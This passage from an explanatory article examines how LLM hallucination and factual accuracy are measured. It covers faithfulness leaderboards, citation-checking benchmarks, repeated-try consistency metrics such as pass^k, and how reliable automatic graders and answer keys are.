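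Kaggle, the data science platform that runs the leaderboard, has since added newer models. According to Doroshenko's newsletter, The Aggregate Digest, GPT-5.2 led Grounding in March 2026 with 76.2%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Search with 85.6% and Parametric with 78.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro still led Multimodal, ahead of 20 other models, with the same 46.9% as in December. So three models led the four parts, and none of the top scores had risen by more than about 2.5 points since December.

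### Vectara's summaries

Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents, has run a simpler test of faithfulness since 2023. A model summarizes a set of articles, and Vectara's own detection model, HHEM, gives each summary a score from 0 to 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, which here means it is inconsistent with the article. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5.

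Refusing to summarize an article doesn't raise a model's hallucination rate, so Vectara also publishes the answer rate. A vague summary worsens neither figure, because the test has no equivalent of the eligibility check in FACTS.

Until late 2025, Vectara's leaderboard used about 1,000 short documents, mostly news stories from CNN and the Daily Mail, and calculated hallucination rates from the 831 that every model had summarized. The August 2025 scores in Ecosyste.ms' *hallucination-leaderboard*, a copy of Vectara's project page, show that a model needs to know little to summarize a short news story faithfully. GLM-4-9B-Chat, with nine billion parameters, had a rate of 1.3%, about the same as GPT-5 at high reasoning (1.4%). Qwen3-0.6B, with well under a billion parameters, had a rate of 3.7%, lower than Claude Opus 4.1 (4.2%) and o3 (6.8%).

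Vectara argued on that page that summarization is "a good analogue to determine how truthful the models are overall". The scores on the same page make this hard to believe, because Qwen3-0.6B scored better than o3 but is very unlikely to know more about the world. Vectara also argued, more convincingly, that faithful summaries are valuable in themselves because many products retrieve documents and have a model summarize them.

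o3's result also helps with the puzzle about its Grounding score. Vectara's test ignores usefulness, and o3 still did worse than most other OpenAI models, so unsupported additions probably account for at least part of its trouble on Grounding.

By late 2025, the best models all scored near zero. Vectara replaced the documents with more than 7,700 new ones, up to 32,000 tokens long, from fields such as law, medicine, finance and technology. About half are complex texts, such as a reference manual for an electronic chip. The table compares the two versions.

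| Model | Old documents | New documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | Above 10% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% (high reasoning), 4.9% (minimal) | Above 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | Above 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not tested | 13.6% |

The change raised the rates and also altered the models' ranking. On the old documents, gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had a slightly lower rate than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. On the new ones, Flash-Lite had the lowest rate of the leading models, and gpt-oss-120b's was at least three times as high. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 14.3% before the change and above 10% after it, so it may not have risen.

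Vectara changed the prompt and the grader as well as the documents. The prompt now forbids inference and limits a summary to 20% of the original's length. The old rates came from the grader HHEM-2.1, while DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*, a software directory's page about the project, lists the newer HHEM-2.3. Comparing the two columns therefore doesn't isolate the effect of harder documents.

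Comparisons within the new set show how the articles themselves affect the hallucination rate, since the prompt and the grader stay constant. Vectara found that rates were consistently higher on complex articles than on simple ones and generally rose with length. Length may matter partly because a longer article allows a longer summary, which has more room for an unsupported claim, and the test fails the whole summary if it finds one.

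It is less clear why strong reasoning models do worse than a small, cheap one. They may do so because they add background or draw conclusions that go beyond the text. Both Vectara and FACTS Grounding penalize such additions, so a model with more knowledge to draw on has more chances to fail. Neither test measures how many of the additions are true, though even true additions can mislead a user who wants to know what a contract says.

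### HalluHard: checking the citations

In practice, a model often has to find its own documents and report what they say. Tamber, Bao and colleagues note in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that models still often add unsupported or contradictory claims when given relevant documents. FACTS Search grades only the final answer, so it can't detect claims that a cited source contradicts or doesn't support.

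*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) asks models to cite a source for every factual claim and then checks the sources. The benchmark has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After each of the first two answers, another model reads the conversation and asks a natural follow-up question, so each conversation has three answers. The tested model can see its earlier answers.

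For the three subjects other than programming, the grading works as follows:

1. A model extracts claims that come with a citation. The researchers sample up to five from each answer.
2. The grader searches for the cited source, with up to five rounds of searching, and retrieves full web pages and PDFs.
3. It decides whether the source exists and matches the citation (reference grounding).
4. It decides whether the source fully supports the claim (content grounding).

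A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either check. In one example, a model cites the SimpleQA paper correctly but describes the benchmark as covering time-sensitive knowledge, when its questions are supposed to have answers that don't change over time. A grader like SAFE's, which sees only the short extracts on a search results page, could easily miss this error. It could also reject a true claim whose evidence is in a table or footnote.

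Programming answers rarely have citations, so the grader looks for invented software instead, such as a command to install a package that doesn't exist or a call to a function that the named package doesn't contain. One such error fails the whole answer.

The table shows hallucination rates for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without web search.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 (thinking) | GPT-5.2 with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search |
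|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research questions | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

These rates are high partly because the rules are strict. In the legal questions, a citation fails if any detail, such as the year or page, is wrong, and a description fails if the source supports only part of it. A true statement with a wrong page number therefore counts as a hallucination, so the 60% for Opus doesn't mean that 60% of what it wrote was false. The average is also hard to interpret because it combines the share of failed claims in three subjects with the share of failed answers in programming.

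GPT-5.2 had a lower average rate than Opus without search. Search lowered both averages and put Opus's below GPT-5.2's. So the source of information can change which model looks more reliable, even when the opening questions and the grading rules stay the same.

In two cases the rate was slightly higher with search: GPT-5.2 on legal cases (up 2.1 points) and Opus on programming (up 3.3 points). With roughly 1,500 legal claims and 600 programming answers per model, both rises are small enough to be chance, so they aren't good evidence that search did harm. But search clearly didn't help in these cases as it did elsewhere.

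More reasoning had a less consistent effect than search. On legal cases without search, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with reasoning off, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus stayed between 44% and 47% at every setting. Fan and colleagues point out that models write longer, more detailed answers when they reason more, so they make more claims that could be wrong.

### Which errors does search remove?

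Search helps most when the model doesn't know a fact and some page states it plainly. Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1% on SimpleQA for GPT-5 with thinking and web search. Without search, GPT-5 got about half of those questions right in tests by Kalai and colleagues. About 3% of the benchmark's own answers are probably wrong, so the score with search has little room to improve.

Search can also make up for poor recall. On FACTS Parametric, which tests recall without search, the accuracy of GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus ranges from 16% to 76%. The gap was much smaller on FACTS Search, where GPT-5 mini was right on 87.5% of the questions it attempted, Gemini 3 Pro on 87.6% and Claude 4.5 Opus on 88.2%. The models didn't all attempt the same questions, though, because GPT-5 mini declined 22.5% of them and Gemini 3 Pro only 4.4%.

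Invented sources become much rarer too. Fan and colleagues measured the two kinds of failure separately for research questions.

| Model | Bad reference | Content not supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search removed about four fifths of the bad references for both models. It removed only 30% of GPT-5.2's unsupported content, compared with 65% of Opus's. More than half of GPT-5.2's claims still didn't match their source, although the source was nearly always real.

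A likely reason is that the models could find papers more easily than they could read them. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open directly from the links they found. A model that has only a paper's real title and perhaps a short extract may well fill in the rest. Fan and colleagues also found that Claude cited more encyclopedias, while GPT cited more research papers. Opus's lower rate may therefore reflect easier sources as well as more careful reading. A paper may be the better source for a specialist, but claims about it are harder to get right.

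### Which errors does search add?

A model that searches can fail in more ways than one that answers from memory, because it has to choose a query, pick a source, understand it and report it accurately. The number of searches a model makes is a poor guide to its accuracy. On FACTS Search, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 both averaged roughly 3.4 searches per question, but Gemini got 83.8% right and GPT-5.1 got 62.4%.

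Errors are more likely on questions that take several steps. To add up the three boxers' birth years, a model has to find all three. If it finds each one with a probability of 95% and the errors are independent, it finds all three only about 86% of the time.

An answer can be faithful to its source and still be factually wrong, because the source itself can be wrong. Suppose a family history website says that Ines Calloway, the invented botanist, was born in 1913 instead of 1931, and a model copies the date and cites the site. FACTS Search would mark the answer wrong because it compares answers with a key. The answer would pass under HalluHard's rules because the cited page exists and supports the claim.

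Wrong attribution is the reverse problem. The model might correctly give 1931 but cite a page about the University of Glasgow that never mentions Calloway. HalluHard would count this as a hallucination, while FACTS Search would mark it correct. The wrong citation doesn't matter to a reader who only wants the date, but a lawyer who has to cite the source in court could be in serious trouble. A citation may also make readers less likely to check a claim, which would make a false claim more dangerous.

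Mistakes made early in a conversation can carry over into later answers. In HalluHard's three subjects with citations, hallucination rates rose from one answer to the next. Fan and colleagues found that when seven models answered research questions without search, between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references in their first answers appeared again later in the conversation. They think the models were treating their own earlier mistakes as evidence. In programming, hallucination rates fell over the conversation, probably because the questions narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function.

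## Does a model that answers correctly once do so every time?

Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer on one try and a wrong one on the next. A score based on one try per question can't show how often this happens. Evaluators who ask several times use three related metrics:

- pass@1 is the chance that a single try is correct, which is ordinary accuracy;
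- pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* tries is correct;
- pass^*k* is the chance that all *k* tries are correct.

The first two come from tasks like programming, where a test can pick out the one try that works. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer service agents, introduced pass^*k* because such agents have to be right every time.

If a model has a 97% chance of answering each question correctly on each try, its chance of answering the same question correctly four times in a row is 0.97⁴, or 88.5%. But a model can also score 97% by always getting 97 of 100 questions right and always getting the other three wrong.

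| Imaginary model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% chance on every question | 97% | Over 99.99% | 88.5% |
| 97 questions always right, three always wrong | 97% | 97% | 97% |

The two models have the same accuracy, but the first gets questions wrong only on some attempts, while the second gets the same questions wrong every time. The gap between pass@4 (at least one of four attempts is correct) and pass^4 (all four are correct) is therefore wider for the first model.

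In practice, evaluators ask each question *n* times and count the correct answers, *c*. With C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* tries from *n*, the estimates for one question are:

- pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)
- pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

If five of six tries at a question are correct, five of the 15 possible sets of four tries contain only correct answers. So pass^4 is 33% for that question, while pass@4 is 100% because every set contains at least one correct answer.

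On factual questions, a model can get a high pass@*k* by luck. A model that guesses evenly among 20 plausible years has a pass@1 of 5% but a pass@100 of 99.4%. A user who saw all hundred guesses wouldn't know which to believe.

The two metrics can also rank models differently. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave AI agents 507 business tasks, 20 times each. Kimi-K3 had the highest pass@20, 93.9%, but its pass^20 was 17.6%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, 47.5%.

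### Stable accuracy, changing answers

Small changes to a prompt can change a model's answer, just as asking again can. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tested 16 open-weight models from 2021 to 2024 on eight benchmarks with fixed answer options. They call it prompt multiplicity when different versions of a prompt give similar accuracy but different answers to individual questions.

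Some of their changes reordered text instead of rewording it. For TruthfulQA, they shuffled the six example questions that come before the real one. For Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, they shuffled the answer options. For Wiki-FACTOR, which asks for the true continuation of a Wikipedia passage, they used software to paraphrase the text. The table shows two of the models. The ± figures are standard deviations across the versions, and "changed" is the share of questions where at least one version got a different answer.

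| Benchmark (versions) | Llama 2 13B Chat: accuracy | Changed | Llama 3 8B Instruct: accuracy | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (50) | 33.0% ± 1.0 | 21.8% | 39.3% ± 0.8 | 17.1% |
| Wiki-FACTOR (10) | 50.3% ± 1.1 | 47.1% | 48.4% ± 1.2 | 42.3% |
| Med-HALT (20) | 34.8% ± 0.4 | 60.5% | 34.6% ± 0.2 | 31.0% |

A model's accuracy can stay the same while its answers change, because the changes can cancel out. If shuffling the options turns 15 right answers wrong and 15 wrong answers right, accuracy is the same even though 30 answers have changed. On Med-HALT, the two models were almost equally accurate, but Llama 2 changed its answer on about twice as many questions as the other model.

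A question counts as changed if even one of its 20 answers differs from the rest, so the 60.5% doesn't mean that two versions of a prompt usually produce different answers. Testing more versions also gives the answer more chances to change. TruthfulQA had the most versions but the fewest changed answers, possibly because shuffling the examples is a milder change than shuffling the options.

### Guesses and stable errors

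To separate guesses from fixed errors, Ganesh and colleagues calculated the chance that two randomly chosen versions of a prompt get the same answer. They called a question stable if that chance was at least 80%. With 20 versions, a question is stable if the model gives one answer 18 times and another twice (81%), but not if the split is 17 to 3 (73%).

Each question then belongs to one of three groups: consistently right, consistently wrong, or random. An unstable answer counts as random even if it was right in the benchmark's standard version. On TruthfulQA and Med-HALT, accuracy was typically 25–30%, but models were consistently right on only 15–20% of the questions, so some of the measured accuracy was luck.

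Most of the errors on TruthfulQA were stable, as one would expect from a test of popular misconceptions. For example, Llama 3 8B Instruct consistently named Rosa Parks as the first person in the US civil rights movement to refuse to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier, but Parks is much more famous. Far more of the answers on Med-HALT were random. When asked for the minimum number of lobes needed to form a permanent tooth, the same model answered one, two, three and four on different attempts. The answer key gives four.

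On a question about a pregnant patient with Lyme disease, Llama 3 8B chose different drugs depending on the order of the options. The Instruct version made the same error every time, choosing tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. A doctor who asked twice might notice the changing answers but not the repeated error.

These numbers may not apply to current chatbots. Ganesh and colleagues counted the option with the highest probability as the model's answer instead of letting the model write one. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), which tested seven models with 12 prompt templates, found that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts came from this kind of scoring and from rigid answer matching. Performance varied much less when another model judged the answers. But this finding concerns overall performance, which was already stable in most of the results above, so it doesn't rule out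 changes on individual questions.

### Humanity's First Exam

For newer models, the best evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark released in November 2026. It tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants that test the same skill but can have different answers. In one family, the model has to name the colors of certain letters on a sign, and each variant has a different sign and rule for choosing the letters.

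Each model tried each prompt six times. The family score, family pass^4, is the product of the pass^4 values of the family's four prompts. It estimates the chance that 16 tries, four at each prompt, are all correct. If a model gets three prompts right every time and the fourth on five of six tries, its score for that family is 33%. The benchmark averages the scores over all families.

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on single tries, but their family scores, which require 16 correct tries, averaged 85.8%. If all errors were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would have a family score of only 61% (0.97¹⁶).

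The table compares the measured scores with two baselines. The first treats all 16 tries as independent. The second uses each model's measured pass^4 and treats only the four prompts as independent.

| Model | Single try | All 16 tries independent (derived) | Four prompts independent (derived) | Measured family score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 90% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 65% | 84% | 86.9% |
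| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 59% | 84% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 59% | 81% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 77% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 34% | 70% | 73.7% |

The models did far better than the first baseline and only slightly better than the second. They therefore tend to fail the same prompts repeatedly, but failing one prompt only weakly predicts failing its close variants. Among the 12 best models, between 61% and 85% of the prompt families with any failure had failures on just one prompt.

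GPT-6.2 Astra is close to the imaginary model with permanent errors. Its pass@4 was 97.9% and its pass^4 was 97.5%, so asking again would rarely have corrected a mistake. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the lowest-ranked model, had a pass@4 of 83.6% and a pass^4 of 52.6%, so its answers changed much more often. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the family score came from prompts that a model failed on all six tries.

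Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks, because they solve nearly every family at least once. That is a low bar, since it takes only one correct answer in 16 tries at four different problems. One family counts as solvable even though most of the models had trouble with one of its problems. The 18 models failed that problem in 78 of 108 tries, but failed the other three only 11 times in total.

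The exam also isn't a sample of everyday requests, because the researchers kept only prompts that had made at least one model fail during development. They also dropped families if fewer than three of four people could solve the original prompt. On the remaining originals, people working without tools were right 90.8% of the time, below the top models' single-try scores. Nobody tested people repeatedly or on the variants, so there is no human family score.

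The exam's main limitation as a measure of factual accuracy is its subject matter. About 73% of the wrong answers were failures of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging where an arrow points. Only 12 of the 544 prompts test whether a model recognizes that something didn't happen or doesn't exist. The exam provides good evidence that a model can have a high single-try score and still fail repeatedly, but little evidence of how reliably models recall facts.

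### Repeated questions about recalled facts

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested recall more directly. They wrote four questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with two phrasings in each direction. For example, one question might be where Oasis played their first gig, and the reverse would be which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Thirteen models answered each question eight times.

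A fact counted as known only if more than half of the gradable answers to each of the four questions were correct. To test whether a model had stored the fact, the researchers also gave it the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact and had it complete the sentence or answer a question. The fact counted as stored if the model was right more than half the time on either task.

By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models had stored 95–98% of the facts. With reasoning turned off, they still failed the stricter test on 25–33% of them. The 95–98% figure could be too high, because the text leading up to a fact may contain clues. Even so, a wrong answer doesn't always mean that the model never learned the fact, and rephrasing the question may bring it out. A fact counts as known if the model answers correctly at least five times out of eight, so the share of facts that models get right every time is probably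 lower than the share counted as known.

Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found a similar benefit with up to 100 tries per question. Reasoning raised pass@*k* for all three models they tested, on both SimpleQA Verified and a second set of factual questions. The second set used kinds of question with many possible answers, which makes lucky guesses less likely to be correct. Even meaningless reasoning helped Gemini 2.5 Flash. When they replaced its reasoning with "Let me think." repeated many times, its pass@1 on SimpleQA Verified was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning.

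### What asking again can reveal

Asking a question again is a good way to expose a guess. A model that guesses evenly among four dates will give the same date in three separate tries only one time in 16. It is better to start a new conversation each time, because a model that can see its earlier answer may repeat it. The tries can be on different days, and the fact-checking charity Full Fact has found that some answers change from one day to the next.

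If a model gives different answers when asked the same question repeatedly, at most one of them is right, and the user needs another source to tell which. Taking the most common answer helps when the model is usually right. If each try is independent and has an 80% chance of being right, the majority of three tries is right about 90% of the time. Taking the most common answer doesn't help when that answer is a misconception.

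Repeating a question doesn't expose an error that the model makes every time. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) calls a model "sure" of an answer if it gives the same one in at least nine of ten tries, but warns that a sure answer can still be wrong. Agreement between tries is evidence that the model isn't guessing, but much weaker evidence that the answer is true. Asking the model how confident it is doesn't solve this either, since models are often overconfident.

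Asking a question twice may be a less useful check for larger models. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that errors repeated across tries stayed as common, or became more common, as models grew. GPT-6.2 Astra's results on Humanity's First Exam fit this pattern, though on different tasks. If a model makes few mistakes and repeats nearly all of them, asking twice will rarely catch one.

Automatic hallucination detectors that rely on a model's own uncertainty tend to distinguish stable from unstable answers more reliably than right from wrong ones. Ganesh and colleagues tested four detection scores on three benchmarks. The scores differed significantly between stable and unstable answers in 11 of the 12 combinations, but between right and wrong answers in only six. On TruthfulQA, where most errors were stable, none of the four scores differed significantly between right and wrong answers.

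Catching a stable error requires information from outside the model. In one of the paper's examples, Llama 3 8B Instruct mostly chose a sentence saying that a bar owner named Tarracino retired in 1992. When the researchers added a Wikipedia search, it retrieved a document with the correct year, 1989, for some paraphrases of the prompt, and the model then chose the correct year. For other paraphrases, the search retrieved different documents and the error remained. The answers became less consistent, but a user who asked more than once might now notice the mistake.

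A second model can also help catch a mistake, unless it makes the same one. On Humanity's First Exam, at least two models failed in 122 of the 136 families. In 83 of those, a single prompt accounted for at least half of all the failed tries, so different companies' models often failed the same problem. Models that learned a popular misconception from similar text could likewise give the same wrong answer.

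## Can the graders and answer keys be trusted?

In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), two automatic graders scored the same answers from Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, to 3,610 questions that people had typed into Google. ROUGE, an older score based on word overlap, marked 7.8% of the answers correct, while GPT-4o mini, a language model that compared each answer with the key, marked 39.0% correct.

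### Why word overlap fails

The study scored answers with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that appear in the same order in both the answer and the key. It divides the length of that series by the number of words in the answer and by the number in the key, then takes the harmonic mean of the two results. Answers that scored at least 0.3 counted as correct.

Suppose the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the key is "1813". The reply "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813" shares only one of its 12 words with the key, so it scores 0.15 and fails. If the key is "24 episodes", the wrong answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 and passes.

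The table shows the accuracy of two models on the Google questions and on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The models had to answer the SQuAD questions without seeing the passages. In each cell, the first figure comes from ROUGE and the second from GPT-4o mini.

| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Google, no examples in the prompt | 24.2% → 43.2% | 7.8% → 39.0% |
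| Google, five examples | 28.1% → 29.2% | 20.9% → 35.8% |
| SQuAD, no examples | 20.2% → 25.0% | 5.8% → 25.3% |
| SQuAD, five examples | 22.0% → 18.3% | 16.0% → 22.6% |

Adding five examples of short answers to the prompt nearly tripled Mistral's accuracy on the Google questions as measured by ROUGE, but slightly lowered it as measured by GPT-4o mini. The examples probably just made Mistral's answers shorter. Llama also ranks first in every row when scored with ROUGE, but Mistral ranks first in both rows with examples when scored with GPT-4o mini.

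The study mainly examines hallucination detectors, programs that try to spot false answers without an answer key, often by measuring the model's uncertainty. Researchers had commonly tested whether these detectors could identify the answers that ROUGE marked wrong. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more likely to be false than a random correct one, so guessing scores 0.5.

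On Mistral's answers to the Google questions, a detector based on the probabilities the model assigned to its own words scored 0.852 with ROUGE's labels and 0.584 with GPT-4o mini's. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop because it divides the difference by the lower score. The usual method, dividing by the higher score, gives 31%. The detector's apparent advantage over guessing, which would score 0.5, fell by three quarters.

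With ROUGE's labels, answer length was a better detector (0.934) than any of the sophisticated ones, because ROUGE marks long answers wrong whether or not they are true. With GPT-4o mini's labels, length scored only 0.634. Some detectors' scores changed much less between the two sets of labels. The average score for semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies between tries, fell from 0.782 to 0.712 for Mistral and rose slightly for Llama.

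GPT-4o mini makes mistakes as a grader too. Three people who checked 200 answers agreed with 74% of its hallucination labels and 40% of ROUGE's. But the researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two graders disagreed, so both are probably more reliable on ordinary answers.

### Differences that similarity metrics miss

In *Response drift across frontier large language models*, Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026) had 47 people rate how faithfully ten chatbots' answers to 62 open-ended questions matched answers written by experts. The researchers converted the ratings into a deviation score from 0% (a perfect match) to 100%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 47.0% and ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, averaged about 80.5%. This gap of 33.5 points shrank to 1.2 points on automatic text-similarity metrics.

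That ratio depends partly on the scales, since similarity scores for fluent answers to the same question may all fall within a narrow range. The correlation is better evidence against the metrics, because similarity explained less than 2% of the variation in human ratings, and people gave slightly worse ratings to answers that scored as more similar to the expert's.

A correct answer could get a low rating in the study if its emphasis differed from the expert's, so the ratings don't show that GPT-5.2 gets four fifths of its facts wrong. Eight of the ten chatbots averaged less than 2 out of 5, which is hard to believe as a measure of correctness. The raters had also collected the answers themselves, so they may have recognized some even with the names removed.

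### Answers made worse in steps

A more direct test of a grader is to add errors to correct answers and see whether the score falls. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, did this with 100 questions from Google's Natural Questions dataset, each with a paragraph-long answer. They made five versions of every answer, from A0 (correct) to A4 (mostly wrong):

1. A language model paraphrases the correct answer to produce A0.
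2. Software picks out the factual parts, such as names, dates and quantities, and drops any that overlap with the question.
3. A language model ranks the remaining facts by importance, and the program keeps roughly the top 80%.
4. The program sorts these facts into four groups, each with a mix of major and minor ones.
5. A language model replaces the first group with plausible falsehoods to produce A1, then the second group as well to produce A2, and so on.

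In one example, A1 changes the adoption date of the Declaration of Independence from July 4, 1776 to August 5. A2 also changes the year to 1781, A3 describes the federal holiday as an unofficial event, and A4 states that the colonies left Spanish rule.

For 20 of the questions, two people compared the program's versions with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. They had no clear joint preference in 82.5% of the pairs with added errors. Their individual choices agreed only slightly more often than chance, so the result is modest evidence that the program's versions are as good as the expert's.

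The researchers then tested two kinds of grader, both with access to the reference answer. Judges are language models that read the whole answer and give it a score. Claim checkers, such as the widely used RAGAS, split the answer and the reference into claims and compare them. In the table, Pearson's correlation measures how steadily the score falls as errors are added, and Kendall's tau measures how well the scores rank the five versions. A perfect grader would get −1 on both.

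| Grader | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 7B, judge | −0.62 | −0.70 |
| Phi-4 14B, judge | −0.74 | −0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, judge | −0.74 | −0.86 |
| RAGAS with GPT-4o mini, claim checker | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Llama 3.3 70B with a small classifier, claim checker | −0.83 | −0.94 |
| Gemma 3 12B with a small classifier, claim checker | −0.82 | −0.96 |

The claim checkers' scores tracked the errors more closely than those of any of the six judges. RAGAS's average score fell steadily from 1 to about 0.2, which is close to the share of facts that the program left unchanged. The scores from Prometheus 2, a model trained specifically for grading, changed much less, because it often marked correct answers down too much or errors down too little. Llama 3.3 70B did better when it only split the text into claims and a small classifier compared them.

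This test suits claim checkers, though, because it adds errors by changing individual facts, which are what a claim checker counts. The question in the Independence Day example was whom the United States won its independence from. In versions A1 to A3, the colonies still leave British rule, so a judge that grades only whether the reply answers the question could reasonably give all three full marks.

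All six judges were open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters, and the experiments date from 2025, so the results may not apply to the best current models. Gharsallah and colleagues didn't test whether harmless changes affect the score, but they cite earlier work in which adding empty phrases such as "the document discusses" raised the scores some specialized classifiers gave.

### How often graders in use are wrong

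Validation studies compare a grader's verdicts with human verdicts. Most report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the grader's flags that are right) and recall (the share of real cases it flags). Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for passes and failures, so a grader can't get a high score by passing everything.

On FACTS Multimodal, the grader's macro F1 was 72.3 for judging whether responses covered the essential facts and 78.2 for judging whether they avoided contradictions. In Cheng and colleagues' detailed results for contradictions, the grader missed 21.7% of the real ones and reported contradictions in 17.7% of the material that had none. Only 63% of the contradictions it reported were real.

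The two graders for FACTS Grounding did worse, with a macro F1 of about 65. Cheng and colleagues tested them on 320 responses that people had also graded. The published percentages are enough to work out the counts.

| | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Failed a response that people accepted (derived) | 69 of 252 (27%) | 42 of 252 (17%) |
| Passed a response that people rejected (derived) | 22 of 68 (32%) | 35 of 68 (51%) |
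| Agreement with people | 72% | 76% |

A program that passed every response would have agreed with people 79% of the time, more often than either grader, but it would have caught no errors. On average, the two graders failed 22% of the responses that people accepted. If that rate held across the leaderboard, a model that never strayed from its documents would score about 78%. The top score in March 2026 was 76.2%, so the best models may have little room to improve their scores, even if they still make real mistakes.

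Short answers are easier to grade. For FACTS Parametric, Gemini 2.5 Pro grades each answer three times. Cheng and colleagues found that a panel of Gemini, o3 and Grok 4 ranked the models in the same order, which is some evidence that self-preference, the tendency of models to favor their own answers, did not affect the ranking.

In *MonperrusBench*, the computer scientist Monperrus (2026) tested graders on a subject he knows thoroughly, his own life. He asked 29 models for his biography and marked the false statements himself. He then gave five models a list of all the false statements he had found and asked them which ones appeared in each biography.

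| Grader | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

The best result is impressive, but the task was to match statements to a list, which is much easier than finding new errors. The result also covers only one person's biography. A model's own accuracy was a poor predictor of how well it graded. GPT-4o mini, the worst grader, wrote a biography with no errors, while Gemini 3 Pro's contained four.

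### Testing the faithfulness detectors

Some graders only check whether a document supports a claim. LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 human-labeled datasets, is a common test for them. It uses balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims a grader accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects, so guessing scores 50%. In *HalluGuard* (2025), the open-weight model Qwen3-32B averaged 77.6%, but its scores ranged from 60.2% on ExpertQA to 90.0% on REVEAL. A grader that works well on one kind of text therefore may not work as well on another.

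The human labels in these tests contain errors too, so a perfect detector would lose points on the mislabeled examples. *FaithLens* (2025) uses a cleaned version of LLM-AggreFact and a second dataset, HoVer, because an earlier review found that 9.1% of the original examples were ambiguous and 6.6% had the wrong label.

Vectara's detector, HHEM, flagged 1.3% of GLM-4-9B-Chat's summaries of the old set of news stories as unfaithful. It can't have wrongly flagged much more than 1.3% of the faithful summaries, or the total would have been higher. But it could have missed many unfaithful ones, so the true hallucination rate could be well above 1.3%.

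### Faulty answer keys

A grader that follows the answer key can still give the wrong grade if the key is wrong. When Haas and colleagues turned SimpleQA into SimpleQA Verified, they recorded Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score after each step.

| After this step | Questions left | F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Removing shared sources and near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Removing sources that restrict AI companies' use of their pages | 1,855 | 55.0 |
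| Balancing topics and answer types | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Resolving conflicts between sources | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accepting a range for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Removing easy questions | 1,000 | 55.6 |

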